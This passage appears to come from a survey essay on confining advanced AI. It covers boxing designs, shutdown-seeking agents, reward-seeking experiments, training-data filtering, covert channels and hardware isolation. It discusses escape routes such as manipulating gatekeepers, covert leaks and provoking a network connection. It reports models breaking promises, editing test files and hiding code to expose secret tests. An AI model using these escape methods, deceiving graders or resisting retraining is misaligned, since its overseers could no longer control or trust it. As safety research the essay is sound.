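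They therefore bias BoMAI against such beliefs. A world-model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory to simulate an episode gets an initial weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens. If *β* is one half, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

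Roughly speaking, a world-model is "benign" if an episode's rewards never depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode caused. The theorem says that

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI uses only benign models) → 1 as *β* → 0.

In other words, the designers can make eventual safety as probable as they like by choosing a severe enough penalty on memory.

This relies on two main assumptions, besides a room that lets nothing out and a computer that nobody has tampered with. The first is that BoMAI's set of models includes the true model of the world. The set has to be enormous to include it, so no real computer could run the algorithm. The second is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign takes more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues found modest support for the second assumption in a public leaderboard of learning tasks, where memory use among well-performing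 programs rose with the size of the environment.

The word "eventually" doesn't specify when, and for the early period the paper gives only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn it gets no more points once the door opens well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems likely for an AI that starts out ignorant, but the argument is less convincing for one that has read a large part of the internet before it enters the room.

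Cohen offered prizes for criticism in an online thread, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and the computer engineer Wei Dai won several. In one of his examples, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes and the AI says so, the operator will leave at once and the AI will lose its remaining points, so it says no. Cohen replied that BoMAI can do only tasks the operator can score without leaving, which include giving a plausible-sounding answer to a hard question but not giving the true one.

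Christiano thought this would make the design uncompetitive, because people who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind rivals with less restricted advisers. Cohen and colleagues reply in their paper that once an AI has no ambitions outside the room, its owners can risk experimenting. If a solution proves faulty, they can use the next episode to ask for the strongest argument against a new solution, and learn to judge better.

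This works only if operators discover the fault before it does serious damage. An operator may leave with an impressive drug design and put the drug into production. BoMAI would not have planted a flaw in the design to gain power, but it would have removed one only if the operator could notice it and deduct points.

### Giving the AI a reason to switch itself off

BoMAI is indifferent to power. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal, if it can't achieve that, is to help its users. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also explored giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down.

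The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a button just outside it that shuts the AI down. The builders arrange the inner sandbox so that any worrying ability also gives the AI a quick way to reach the button. For example, they might set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the web, or learned to talk people into visiting pages for it, could then immediately get itself shut down, which is what it wants. Similarly, puzzles about what other people are thinking could give an AI skilled at manipulation a quick way to the button.

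Here the AI tries to set off the alarm instead of avoiding it. An AI too weak to reach the button does useful work instead, while a dangerous one, if all goes well, reaches the button and stops itself before doing anything else.

Conitzer gives an informal theorem about when this would work. Suppose people score an AI's manipulative skill from 0 to 10, consider 8 dangerous, and build an inner sandbox that opens at 5. If they test AIs at 4 and then at 6, the second one shuts itself down and they never build one at 8. For the general result, he has to assume that:

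- the builders have provided an exit for every dangerous ability;
- they test an AI strong enough to reach the button before they build a dangerous one;
- that AI presses the button at once;
- people then stop building stronger ones.

The proof follows almost immediately, but each assumption could easily fail. A jump from 4 to 9 would skip the warning. An AI that had learned in training to finish every task might complete its secondary goal first, possibly changing a great deal in the world. Or it might decide that the surest way to stay off is to leave nobody who could switch it back on. The last assumption could fail if people responded to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again until they had removed the safety margin. Conitzer also worries about an AI that works well for years, becomes indispensable, and then reaches the button.

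He presents the scheme as an addition to other precautions, so it doesn't need an exit for every danger. It might help even if it causes an early shutdown in response to only one. But the scheme depends on the AI wanting to press the button, so it is weakest when training has given the AI some other goal, which is the case boxing was originally meant to cover.

### Do trained models care about reward?

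Developers choose what to reward in training, but this doesn't determine what the trained model cares about. A model that gives correct answers because it values accuracy behaves the same as one that gives them to get a high score, as long as accurate answers score highest. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another.

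Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the two authorities wanted and never showed an AI acting on it.

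Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

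The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports and, on average, across 14 coding tests in which the documents disagreed about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

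For most purposes this is bad news, since a model may be honest only while it thinks honesty is rewarded. For the designers of oracles it is partly encouraging. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI both need an AI that works for its reward, and ordinary training seems to push models in that direction. But the AI must work for nothing else, and the strength of the tendency varies a great deal. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

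The same research casts doubt on the assumption that the AI can't manipulate its grader. Redwood's two models had learned to pass their tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the research group METR, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. These graders were far less secure than those a serious oracle project would use, but the models were also far from superintelligent.

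The experiments also don't show how far ahead the models plan. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Their method can't tell these apart, because both follow the grader while it is monitoring them.

A counterfactual oracle is safe only if the AI wants reward for its own sake and cares about no reward but the current one. An instrumental reward-seeker might give good forecasts for as long as it needed its developers' trust, but it could switch to sending a message that advanced its real goal once it had one. If 1% of answers were erased unread, that message would have a 99% chance of being read, and the oracle would lose only a score that it valued as a means to that goal.

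## What happens if the AI is told less about the world?

An AI can use a message to pursue its own goal only if it has some idea who will read the message and what they will do. Designers who can't be sure what the AI's goals are could therefore try to keep it from knowing enough to plan. In the strictest version of input restriction, the AI wouldn't know that people exist, that it runs on a computer, or that there is anywhere to escape to. Its goals would then matter much less, but it would also be less useful, because people consult an AI for what it knows.

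### Knowledge that the operators can unplug

The mildest form of input restriction keeps background knowledge in a separate store. The operators load reference works onto a read-only disk that the AI can consult. They attach the chemistry volume for a question about solvents and disconnect everything for a question about geometry. Since the AI can't write to the disk, it can't leave notes there for a later copy of itself.

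Unplugging the disk achieves little if the AI's own program already contains the same knowledge. Nearly thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to separate the two. MDL stands for "minimum description length", the size of the shortest description of a thing. He supposed that developers have an AI able to write better AIs, but can't tell what it knows. They ask it to rewrite itself as compactly as it can:

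Improve(*initial AI*, *initial AI*, metric(*tasks*, *min-MDL*)) → *distilled AI*.

The first entry is the AI that does the rewriting, the second is the AI it rewrites, and the third is the measure of success. The new AI has to pass a wide range of tests, but only after a course of lessons. It must therefore be able to learn, but it doesn't need to contain what the lessons will teach, which would only make it bigger. Drexler compares it to a human infant, who can learn any language but starts out knowing none.

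The developers then teach copies of this learner from a measured and audited syllabus. One copy might study only mathematics and become a theorem prover. Another might study structures, heat and airflow, and design hypersonic aircraft without knowing any politics or human language. As with Ord's oracle, each new task starts from a saved copy.

The aircraft-design system still needs to be told what to build. In Drexler's proposal, one program chats and sketches with the user, and a second turns their conversation into a physical specification. The specialist systems receive only that specification, and the part that understands people has no role in the engineering.

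He expected distillation to remove plans as well as facts, because a specific plan for the outside world has to contain details of that world, and those details take up space. An AI might disguise a plan as a working part, but he argued that the distilling process can replace a complicated part with a new, compact one that does the same job, without anyone needing to understand what it discarded.

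But the initial AI, which nobody understands, does the distilling. Drexler assumes that AIs become able to improve other AIs before they develop any dangerous ambition, or that developers can go back to an earlier saved version that has the ability without the ambition. If he is wrong, the AI could return a program that is somewhat larger than necessary because it contains something extra. The developers couldn't detect this by computing the smallest possible size, because no general method for doing so exists. He also warns that specialists that are safe separately might be unsafe when combined, and that it may be extremely hard to judge what an AI could infer from everyday knowledge of the world.

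### A sealed world

The philosopher David Chalmers had already considered a more radical restriction: raising the AI inside a simulated world, with no dealings with ours. He called the ideal a "leakproof" singularity. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of an early talk, his rules were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow "no red pills" and no external input, and go slowly. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill frees people from a simulation.) People would watch the simulated minds, but the minds must not be able to tell how the watchers were reacting.

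In the fuller 2010 version, Chalmers explained why an AI's makers have to keep information about themselves from getting in, as well as control what gets out. An AI far above human level wouldn't need to talk to people to get them to release it. If it had human texts to read, it could work out our psychology and then behave, in its own world, in whatever way would lead the people watching to let it out.

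Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. A simulation that nobody observes is useless, and as soon as people observe it, information has leaked out and affected them. Some information also leaks in through the design. For example, if the simulation stores every position to a fixed number of decimal places, an inhabitant with good enough instruments might notice that nothing ever sits between two neighbouring values, and suspect a computer. Chalmers added that even without such a clue, a sufficiently capable AI might plan for the mere possibility that it has designers.

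He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, since they should give people at least some time to study an AI that controls nothing outside. If the AI looks benign, its makers can allow limited communication and later connect it to the physical world. If it looks dangerous, they could slow its clock, but they may not be entitled to switch it off, because ending a world of conscious minds would be a kind of genocide.

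Simulating a world in detail also takes an enormous amount of computing. A design that needs less computing gives the world simple physics and runs the minds on separate machinery, as video games do. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their bodies. Chalmers expected them to become dualists, believing that mind and matter are different kinds of thing. They would also find it harder to improve themselves, which is an advantage for safety.

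Putting an AI in a simulated world with simpler physics than ours limits how useful it is to its makers. It could still prove theorems that are useful to us, because mathematics is the same in any world, but it would design bridges for the simulation's gravity rather than ours. To get bridges that stand up here, the makers would have to copy our physics into the simulation, which would tell the AI something about the world they are trying to hide from it.

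### How many bits does an escape take?

Later advocates of "input boxing" tried to express the idea as a limit that holds however clever the AI is. They assume that it draws every conclusion its information allows. Its information about the outside world can then come from only two places, its starting state and whatever arrives afterwards. Write *C* for the information it starts with, *N*(*t*) for what it has received by time *t*, and *U*(*t*) for what it has used up by acting. It has available

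*I*(*t*) = *C* + *N*(*t*) − *U*(*t*).

If the easiest escape requires *I*_escape bits of knowledge about the outside, the AI stays in the box as long as *I*(*t*) is below *I*_escape.

The argument draws on a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd on the physics of control. They compared a controller that measures a system to one that acts blindly. Each bit of information gained by measuring lets the controller remove at most one more bit of the system's disorder than it could without measuring.

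A controller has to make sure a lamp is off, and the lamp is equally likely to start on or off. If the controller's button toggles the lamp, it can't succeed more than half the time without information about the lamp's state. One bit is enough for it to succeed every time. If the button only turns the lamp off, the controller needs no information about the lamp's state.

The "off" button is a problem for input boxing because the theorem limits only how much information can improve on blind action. If some crude action happens to open the box, *I*_escape may be close to zero. For example, the AI might go silent until a worried engineer connects the machine to a diagnostic network. An AI can also guess the information it lacks. If it is 20 bits short, a single guess has about a one in a million chance of succeeding, but about a million independent guesses give it a 63% chance. Some information,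 such as the combination of a safe, can also be used repeatedly.

Critics of the one-for-one idea gave the example of a short password that unlocks a long encrypted file, where a few bits of input seem to provide billions. The advocates reply that the file must either be in the box from the start, as part of *C*, or arrive later, as part of *N*, and the designers are limiting both.

This is a good reply, though it makes the starting state very important. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, so telling an AI which one its operator speaks takes about 13 bits. Those 13 bits give the AI a whole vocabulary if the box already contains a dictionary for each language. Without the dictionaries, the AI has to receive the words themselves, and even 10,000 words, each an arbitrary string of five letters, take about 235,000 bits.

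Drexler makes the same distinction when he says that nobody can guess a vocabulary, whether it is Chinese or Klingon. Languages, histories and people's names are accidents, so an AI can't deduce them from general principles. Laws of nature are easier to infer because they are short and apply everywhere. For example, pendulums 1, 4 and 9 metres long take about 2, 4 and 6 seconds to swing back and forth. From these measurements, a good physicist could guess that the time grows with the square root of the length and calculate the local strength of gravity, but nobody, however intelligent, could work out the name of the person who took them.

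So designers can hide history from a clever AI much more reliably than they can hide physics. But nobody knows how to estimate *I*_escape or the length of the shortest dangerous message. The advocates suggest two less demanding policies. Designers could withhold only the information an escape would need, if they can identify it, or delay all information by a day, which would handicap an AI in fast-moving settings such as financial markets.

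### What the questions give away

The designers control what the AI is told at the start, but the operators tell it more each time they ask a question. How much more they have to tell it depends on the subject.

| Request | What the AI has to know | What it could learn about the people asking |
|---|---|---|
| Find the prime factors of this number | Arithmetic | Somebody wants the factors, perhaps to break a cipher |
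| Design an airliner's wing | Airflow, materials, gravity | The density of their air, the load they carry and how far they travel |
| Choose between two treatments | Human biology | What their bodies are made of and what kills them |
| Forecast the effect of a tax | What people want and how they respond to incentives | How to influence them |

The central difficulty with input restriction is that an AI has to understand how people work to give good advice on medicine, economics or politics, and much of that understanding would also help it manipulate a gatekeeper. An AI that only answers questions in mathematics and parts of physics can remain ignorant of people.

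Even a harmless question contains information about its writer. A question of 100 words has about 600 characters, which carry roughly 600 bits at one bit per character. Identifying one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits. Most of the 600 bits concern the subject of the question, but spelling, word choice and the order of topics vary from writer to writer. An AI that had already read a great deal of the operator's writing might recognise them from these habits, while an AI that had read nothing could make little use of a detail such as the spelling "colour".

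Operators can reduce what their questions reveal by putting them into a formal language, as Drexler's second program does. They could also hide the real question among 31 invented ones, so that the AI would need 5 more bits of information to identify it. The AI would then have to answer 32 questions to give the operators the one answer they want, and the invented questions would also reveal something about the operators.

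### Language models start at the other end

The early proposals assumed that an AI would begin with little knowledge and that its makers would decide what to add. Language models instead get their abilities from predicting vast amounts of human writing, so before anyone asks them a question, they have been trained on text about cities, marriages, frauds, passwords and AI boxes.

In the terms of input boxing, *C* is enormous. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, is small by current standards. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up about 110 billion bits, nearly half a million times the data in the two-hour typed session between an AI and its gatekeeper. Much of this data isn't knowledge of the world, but an escape plan wouldn't need much of that knowledge.

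Telling a model to behave as if it knew less doesn't remove the knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a classical Chinese language model with a knowledge cutoff, notes that a modern model retrained on old texts has no true cutoff, and cites an argument that neither prompting nor retraining eliminates anachronisms. To make a model that is actually ignorant of a period, developers have to train it from scratch on data that excludes that period.

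Several groups have tried this by withholding later history from a model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes them as saying that the surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

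Talkie still knows a lot that applies to the later world. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models by the number of bits they need for each byte of text, where a lower number means better prediction. Talkie needed 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for text from after it. A byte holds 8 bits, so even on the later text, Talkie's predictions reduced the number of bits needed by about four fifths. What it had learned about grammar, arithmetic and human nature still applied to text from 1931 onward. An AI with such a cutoff would know nothing of the internet, but it would have read plenty about flattery, blackmail and confidence tricks.

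### Taking one subject out

Developers can also remove a subject from the training data, rather than a time period, and companies increasingly do so with information that could help people build weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on a sensitive area of biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8% to 9% of the data. In a looser version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

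Filtering the training data worked well at limiting what the models themselves knew. When a model had to rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance on the filtered subject. They showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the filtered subject. The protection lasted for as many as 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards that developers add after training.

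This is encouraging for boxing an AI, because an operator typing 40 words a minute without a break would need about 11 years to enter 300 million tokens. The AI is therefore unlikely to relearn a whole subject in bulk through its terminal.

A filtered model can, however, immediately use a single fact it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when each question came with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, made them fail even with the abstract, but none of the defences tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of a filtered model's ability to work from supplied text by keeping sensitive knowledge in a database, like the unpluggable store described earlier, and connecting it only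 for trusted users.

The models were small and had not been trained as chat assistants. The tests were multiple choice, which can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tried teaching the models false biology, which often raised the models' scores.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, leaving the rest of each document in place. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models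 scored near chance on two medical exams, and the effect of filtering grew with model size.

Both experiments removed knowledge found in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked, since other researchers who filtered out toxic text had much less success in preventing toxic behaviour. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to the early advocates' purpose. A boxed AI would most need to know how people think and what moves them, and almost everything people write contains some of that knowledge. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove nearly all novels, letters, news and history.

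### How much does an imperfect filter let through?

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that catches 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removes is harmless. The 2% it misses can matter, because a model can learn from a small amount of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

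Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how far a model gets with only a fraction of the relevant lessons. One of their subjects was check in chess, where a player has to protect a threatened king. The models read whole games, but training corrected their predictions for only a fraction *f* of the replies to check. At the same level of general progress, the odds that a model gave to a legal reply followed

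odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model with all the lessons and odds(0) to a model with none. Suppose the fully taught model gives a legal reply odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, and the untaught one gives it even odds. A model with a tenth of the lessons then reaches 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8 to 1, or 74%. A filter that catches 90% of the lessons would in this case prevent less than half of the improvement. The same formula predicted how well a model with 7 billion parameters learned the capitals of countries, but most other skills needed extra adjustments.

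Marosi and Antal also trained some models on games in which no check ever occurred, and these models chose among legal replies to check nearly as well as fully taught models. At their first check, the legal reply they ranked highest matched the human's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully taught models. They were worse at identifying which replies were legal. In one test, each pair of positions offered the same two moves, but the move that was legal in one position was illegal in the other. The largest of these models chose the legal move in both positions for 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for fully taught models.

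A model catches up quickly once the filtered material is returned to its training data. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It then closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability, and that better models need less data to regain it.

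Studies of other fields broadly agree. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found that filtering weakened models in the withheld area, especially larger models, but that a modest amount of further training restored the lost ability. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by suppressing medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone. These safeguards are for models that anyone can download and retrain. The makers of a boxed AI control its training, so retraining is a smaller risk for them than what the AI works out unaided.

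### Working out what was left out

Language models can combine facts from different parts of their training, even if those facts never appear together. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early demonstration in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

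In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues showed that models could recover a fact that no single document revealed. They trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number, and the model could then name that city as Paris. In principle, the distances to three known cities are enough to locate a place. Deleting every mention of the city's name from the training data would therefore hide very little if the distances remained.

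More recent work finds related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models used facts from earlier training to explain examples they were given later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. The model also began to act in other ways as if it lived in the 19th century.

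In all these cases the model already knew a lot. It could find Paris because it knew where the other cities were, and it could imitate a Victorian because it had read Victorian writing. As with the 13 bits that select a dictionary, a small clue reveals the most to an AI that already knows the rest. Hiding one fact from an AI with broad knowledge is therefore much harder than keeping an AI ignorant of a whole field. A secret about the AI's own situation, such as the name of the laboratory that runs it, is usually a single fact with many clues around it.

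It is still unclear how far an AI can infer beyond its data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model that had read nothing later than 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). Success would show that a capable AI can work out a theory that was withheld from it. A model that goes beyond its data will also make mistakes. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that discoveries lie on a narrow frontier of conjectures, and that even there they are mixed with falsehoods. An AI that couldn't run experiments would have trouble telling which of its guesses about the outside world were right.

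An AI that is told less about the world may still be able to tell that something is missing. Rathi and Radford found that a simple test on their filtered models' internal signals could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as in an unfiltered model. They suggest that a model can distinguish material it was trained on from material it wasn't. When they trained the models to decline medical questions, those with the medical tokens removed learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. This is convenient for a company that wants polite refusals, but if designers hope a boxed AI will never suspect that there are people outside, the gap in its knowledge could itself be a clue.

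## Can anyone be sure that nothing else gets in or out?

Limiting what an AI can send and learn through its terminal protects people only if the terminal is its sole connection to the world. Lampson's 1973 paper shows how hard that is to guarantee, even for ordinary software.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson called the untrusted program the service, and listed seven ways it might pass a customer's private data to its owner. For example, the service could write the data to a file that its owner can open, or store the data until the owner next runs the service. It could also hide information in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. If the bill can take any of 1,024 amounts, it carries 10 bits.

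He sorted these paths into three kinds:

- storage channels, such as a file that the service can write and somebody else can read;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill, which exist for a good reason but can carry extra information;
- covert channels, such as the service's effect on the speed of the computer.

Total isolation is the simplest rule that would stop every leak. The service would keep no memory between uses and never call another program. But programs call the operating system whenever they read a file or print a character, so Lampson considered this rule impractical. He therefore allowed the service to call other programs, as long as the customer trusted them or confined them too. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it to block every leak. Its designers would first have to list every channel that could leak information. Lampson thought the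 number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means that the customer decides everything the service puts into them. The customer could write the bill, using the owner's published prices, and the owner could refuse the job if the amount was wrong. Companies already do this when they send a supplier a purchase order. For covert channels, the operating system also has to enforce the customer's decision. It might slow the service down or add needless disk operations, so that an observer sees the same activity whatever data the service is handling. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how many bits a covert channel carries.

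The operators of an AI box can mask the timing of its answers by releasing each one at a fixed time, as Christiano's filter did, and can mask the computer's activity by keeping it equally busy whatever the AI is doing. But they can't mask the answer itself, because they would need to work out independently what it should be. A customer can do this for a service's bill, but operators who could do it for the AI's answer would have little reason to ask the AI.

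A leak also needs a recipient. The owner of Lampson's service knows which signals to look for, but a boxed AI may have nobody outside who would recognise a coded message, so many covert channels would be useless to it. These channels become more dangerous if another AI with similar training can observe traces of the boxed AI's activity.

### Yampolskiy's version for AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), a response to Chalmers's idea of a "leakproof" singularity. He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI where it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the people in charge authorise it. This covers information going in as well as out, while Lampson was concerned only with data getting out. Yampolskiy also graded arrangements by how much the AI may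 send and receive, from free communication in both directions to none.

Anything that the AI can influence and somebody else can observe is a possible covert channel. Yampolskiy's later essay *The AI containment problem* gives the example of a computer's cooling fan. Once designers have thought of the fan, they can run it at a constant speed, but they still have Lampson's problem of not knowing whether their list of channels is complete.

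One of Yampolskiy's stricter measures is to ask the AI only a few yes/no questions and shuffle the answers securely before anyone sees them. If a device shuffled the answers to ten questions, a reader would learn only how many were "yes". That leaves 11 possible results instead of 1,024, or about 3.5 bits instead of 10. But the operators usually need to know which answer belongs to which question, and once they undo the shuffle they recover all 10 bits. Shuffling is more useful against someone who reads the answers by accident, such as a technician who sees the screen.

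Unlike the early advocates, who envisioned eventually releasing the AI, Yampolskiy concluded that people should never let an AI out of its box. Yet he also thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely. He hoped only that his protocol would give researchers some extra time to find a permanent solution.

### When one bit is too many

Nobody can be sure of closing every covert channel, so Lampson's less demanding option of limiting a channel's capacity matters a great deal. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that such a limit may protect much less against AI than against ordinary software.

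He considers a service and an owner that are both trained AI systems, able to reason about each other. The customer can no longer write the bill and can check only that the amount is roughly plausible. The total leak still can't exceed the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills. But a reasoning agent, unlike an ordinary program, might have a reason to leak the most damaging part of the data first. If the service and its owner would both consider the same fact the most damaging, the service can send just the value of that fact, without using any bits to identify it.

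Suppose a patient's record contains 10,000 bits, and the most damaging fact in it is whether the patient has an illness that affects one person in a hundred. The information in that fact is, on average,

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

A designer who cuts the possible leak from 10,000 bits to 1 has removed 99.99% of it without protecting that fact at all.

According to Schroeder de Witt, limiting bits also limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender doesn't choose strategically what to send, the sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. In this example, the last condition means less than 0.08 bits.

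For a box containing one AI, the second condition is the most promising, because the operators can try to keep other AIs away from the AI's output and the records of its activity. They could also reword its messages before anyone reads them. Hidden messages can be practically undetectable under suitable assumptions, but none of the methods Schroeder de Witt surveys comes with a general guarantee against a monitor who alters the text. However, rewording can make the output less useful, and it leaves intact any message that depends on meaning instead of wording.

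He also doubts that better monitoring will keep up with better AI, because improved monitors mostly help people measure and reduce a leak, while improved agents can do more harm with whatever leak remains. He is arguing from general tendencies and offers no measurements comparing the two. The evidence that language models can settle on a shared convention without discussing it comes largely from coordination games.

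### Walls and air gaps

Crude physical barriers like Armstrong's concrete bunker have no software for an AI to attack. But they protect people only if the designers know about every physical connection between the inside and the outside.

Even a sealed room has connections to the outside. It needs electricity, and air if a person sits in it. Any running computer also has to get rid of heat, so total isolation is impossible even in principle. Designers can mask these connections. For example, they could cool the computer with a large tank of water. A machine that uses 10 kilowatts heats ten tonnes of water by less than one degree Celsius an hour, so brief changes in its activity would hardly affect the tank's temperature.

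An air gap, which disconnects a computer from the internet, also doesn't protect what is in the room with the AI, as James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy point out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the successor to their 2016 survey. The makers put the AI in a box to test it, so they need to be sure that it can't alter the test results, interfere with the monitoring equipment or leave something behind in the hardware. If it can falsify the tests, it may mislead them into releasing it.

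A laboratory therefore needs barriers inside the computer as well as around it.

### Software that keeps programs apart

The usual tools for isolating a program are sandboxes, which restrict its access to the operating system, and virtual machines, which give it what looks like a computer of its own. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major product had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. New flaws were appearing at a rate that suggested there were many more. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy for humans to spot, but saw no reason to believe that any of the products would withstand an AI smarter than its guards.

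Modern AI makes isolation harder. A large model runs on many connected computers, so the barrier has to surround the whole cluster while still letting those computers exchange data. The model also uses graphics processors, whose control software is complicated and needs privileged access to the hardware.

Formal verification is an alternative to finding flaws one by one. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The best-known example in this field is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel (the core that controls what all other programs may do). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The machine-checked proof was about 200,000 lines long. In 2013 another proof showed that seL4 can keep programs from passing information to each other through the storage it manages.

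That proof covers Lampson's storage channels but not timing, which his best-known covert channel uses. It also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. After verification, the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the hardware and the specification. This is a considerable improvement, because a short list of assumptions is much easier to examine than millions of lines of code. However, a channel that the specification leaves out may still be open.

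In *Guillotine* (2025), James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose designing hardware and software together to contain a dangerous AI. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that creates and controls virtual machines. Ordinary hypervisors share processors and memory with the programs they control, so a program can learn about its hypervisor by observing the hardware. Guillotine would need processors, memory, storage and network equipment designed to prevent this. If the isolation failed anyway, operators could disconnect the network cables with electromechanical switches or, as a last resort, flood the data centre.

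The proposal assumes that manufacturers will make the special hardware and that somebody will notice trouble early enough to use the switches. It also assumes that the operators will be willing to destroy a very expensive machine on evidence that may be ambiguous.

### An AI that runs in code

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it can't read. A simple version uses addition on numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99. Suppose the owner of the data wants a helper to add 17 and 25 without seeing either number. The owner adds a secret random number to each, say 60 and 58, which gives 77 and 83. The helper adds these to get 160, which becomes 60. The owner then subtracts the two secret numbers, which total 118, and gets −58, which becomes 42. The helper has done the addition but has learned nothing about the original numbers.

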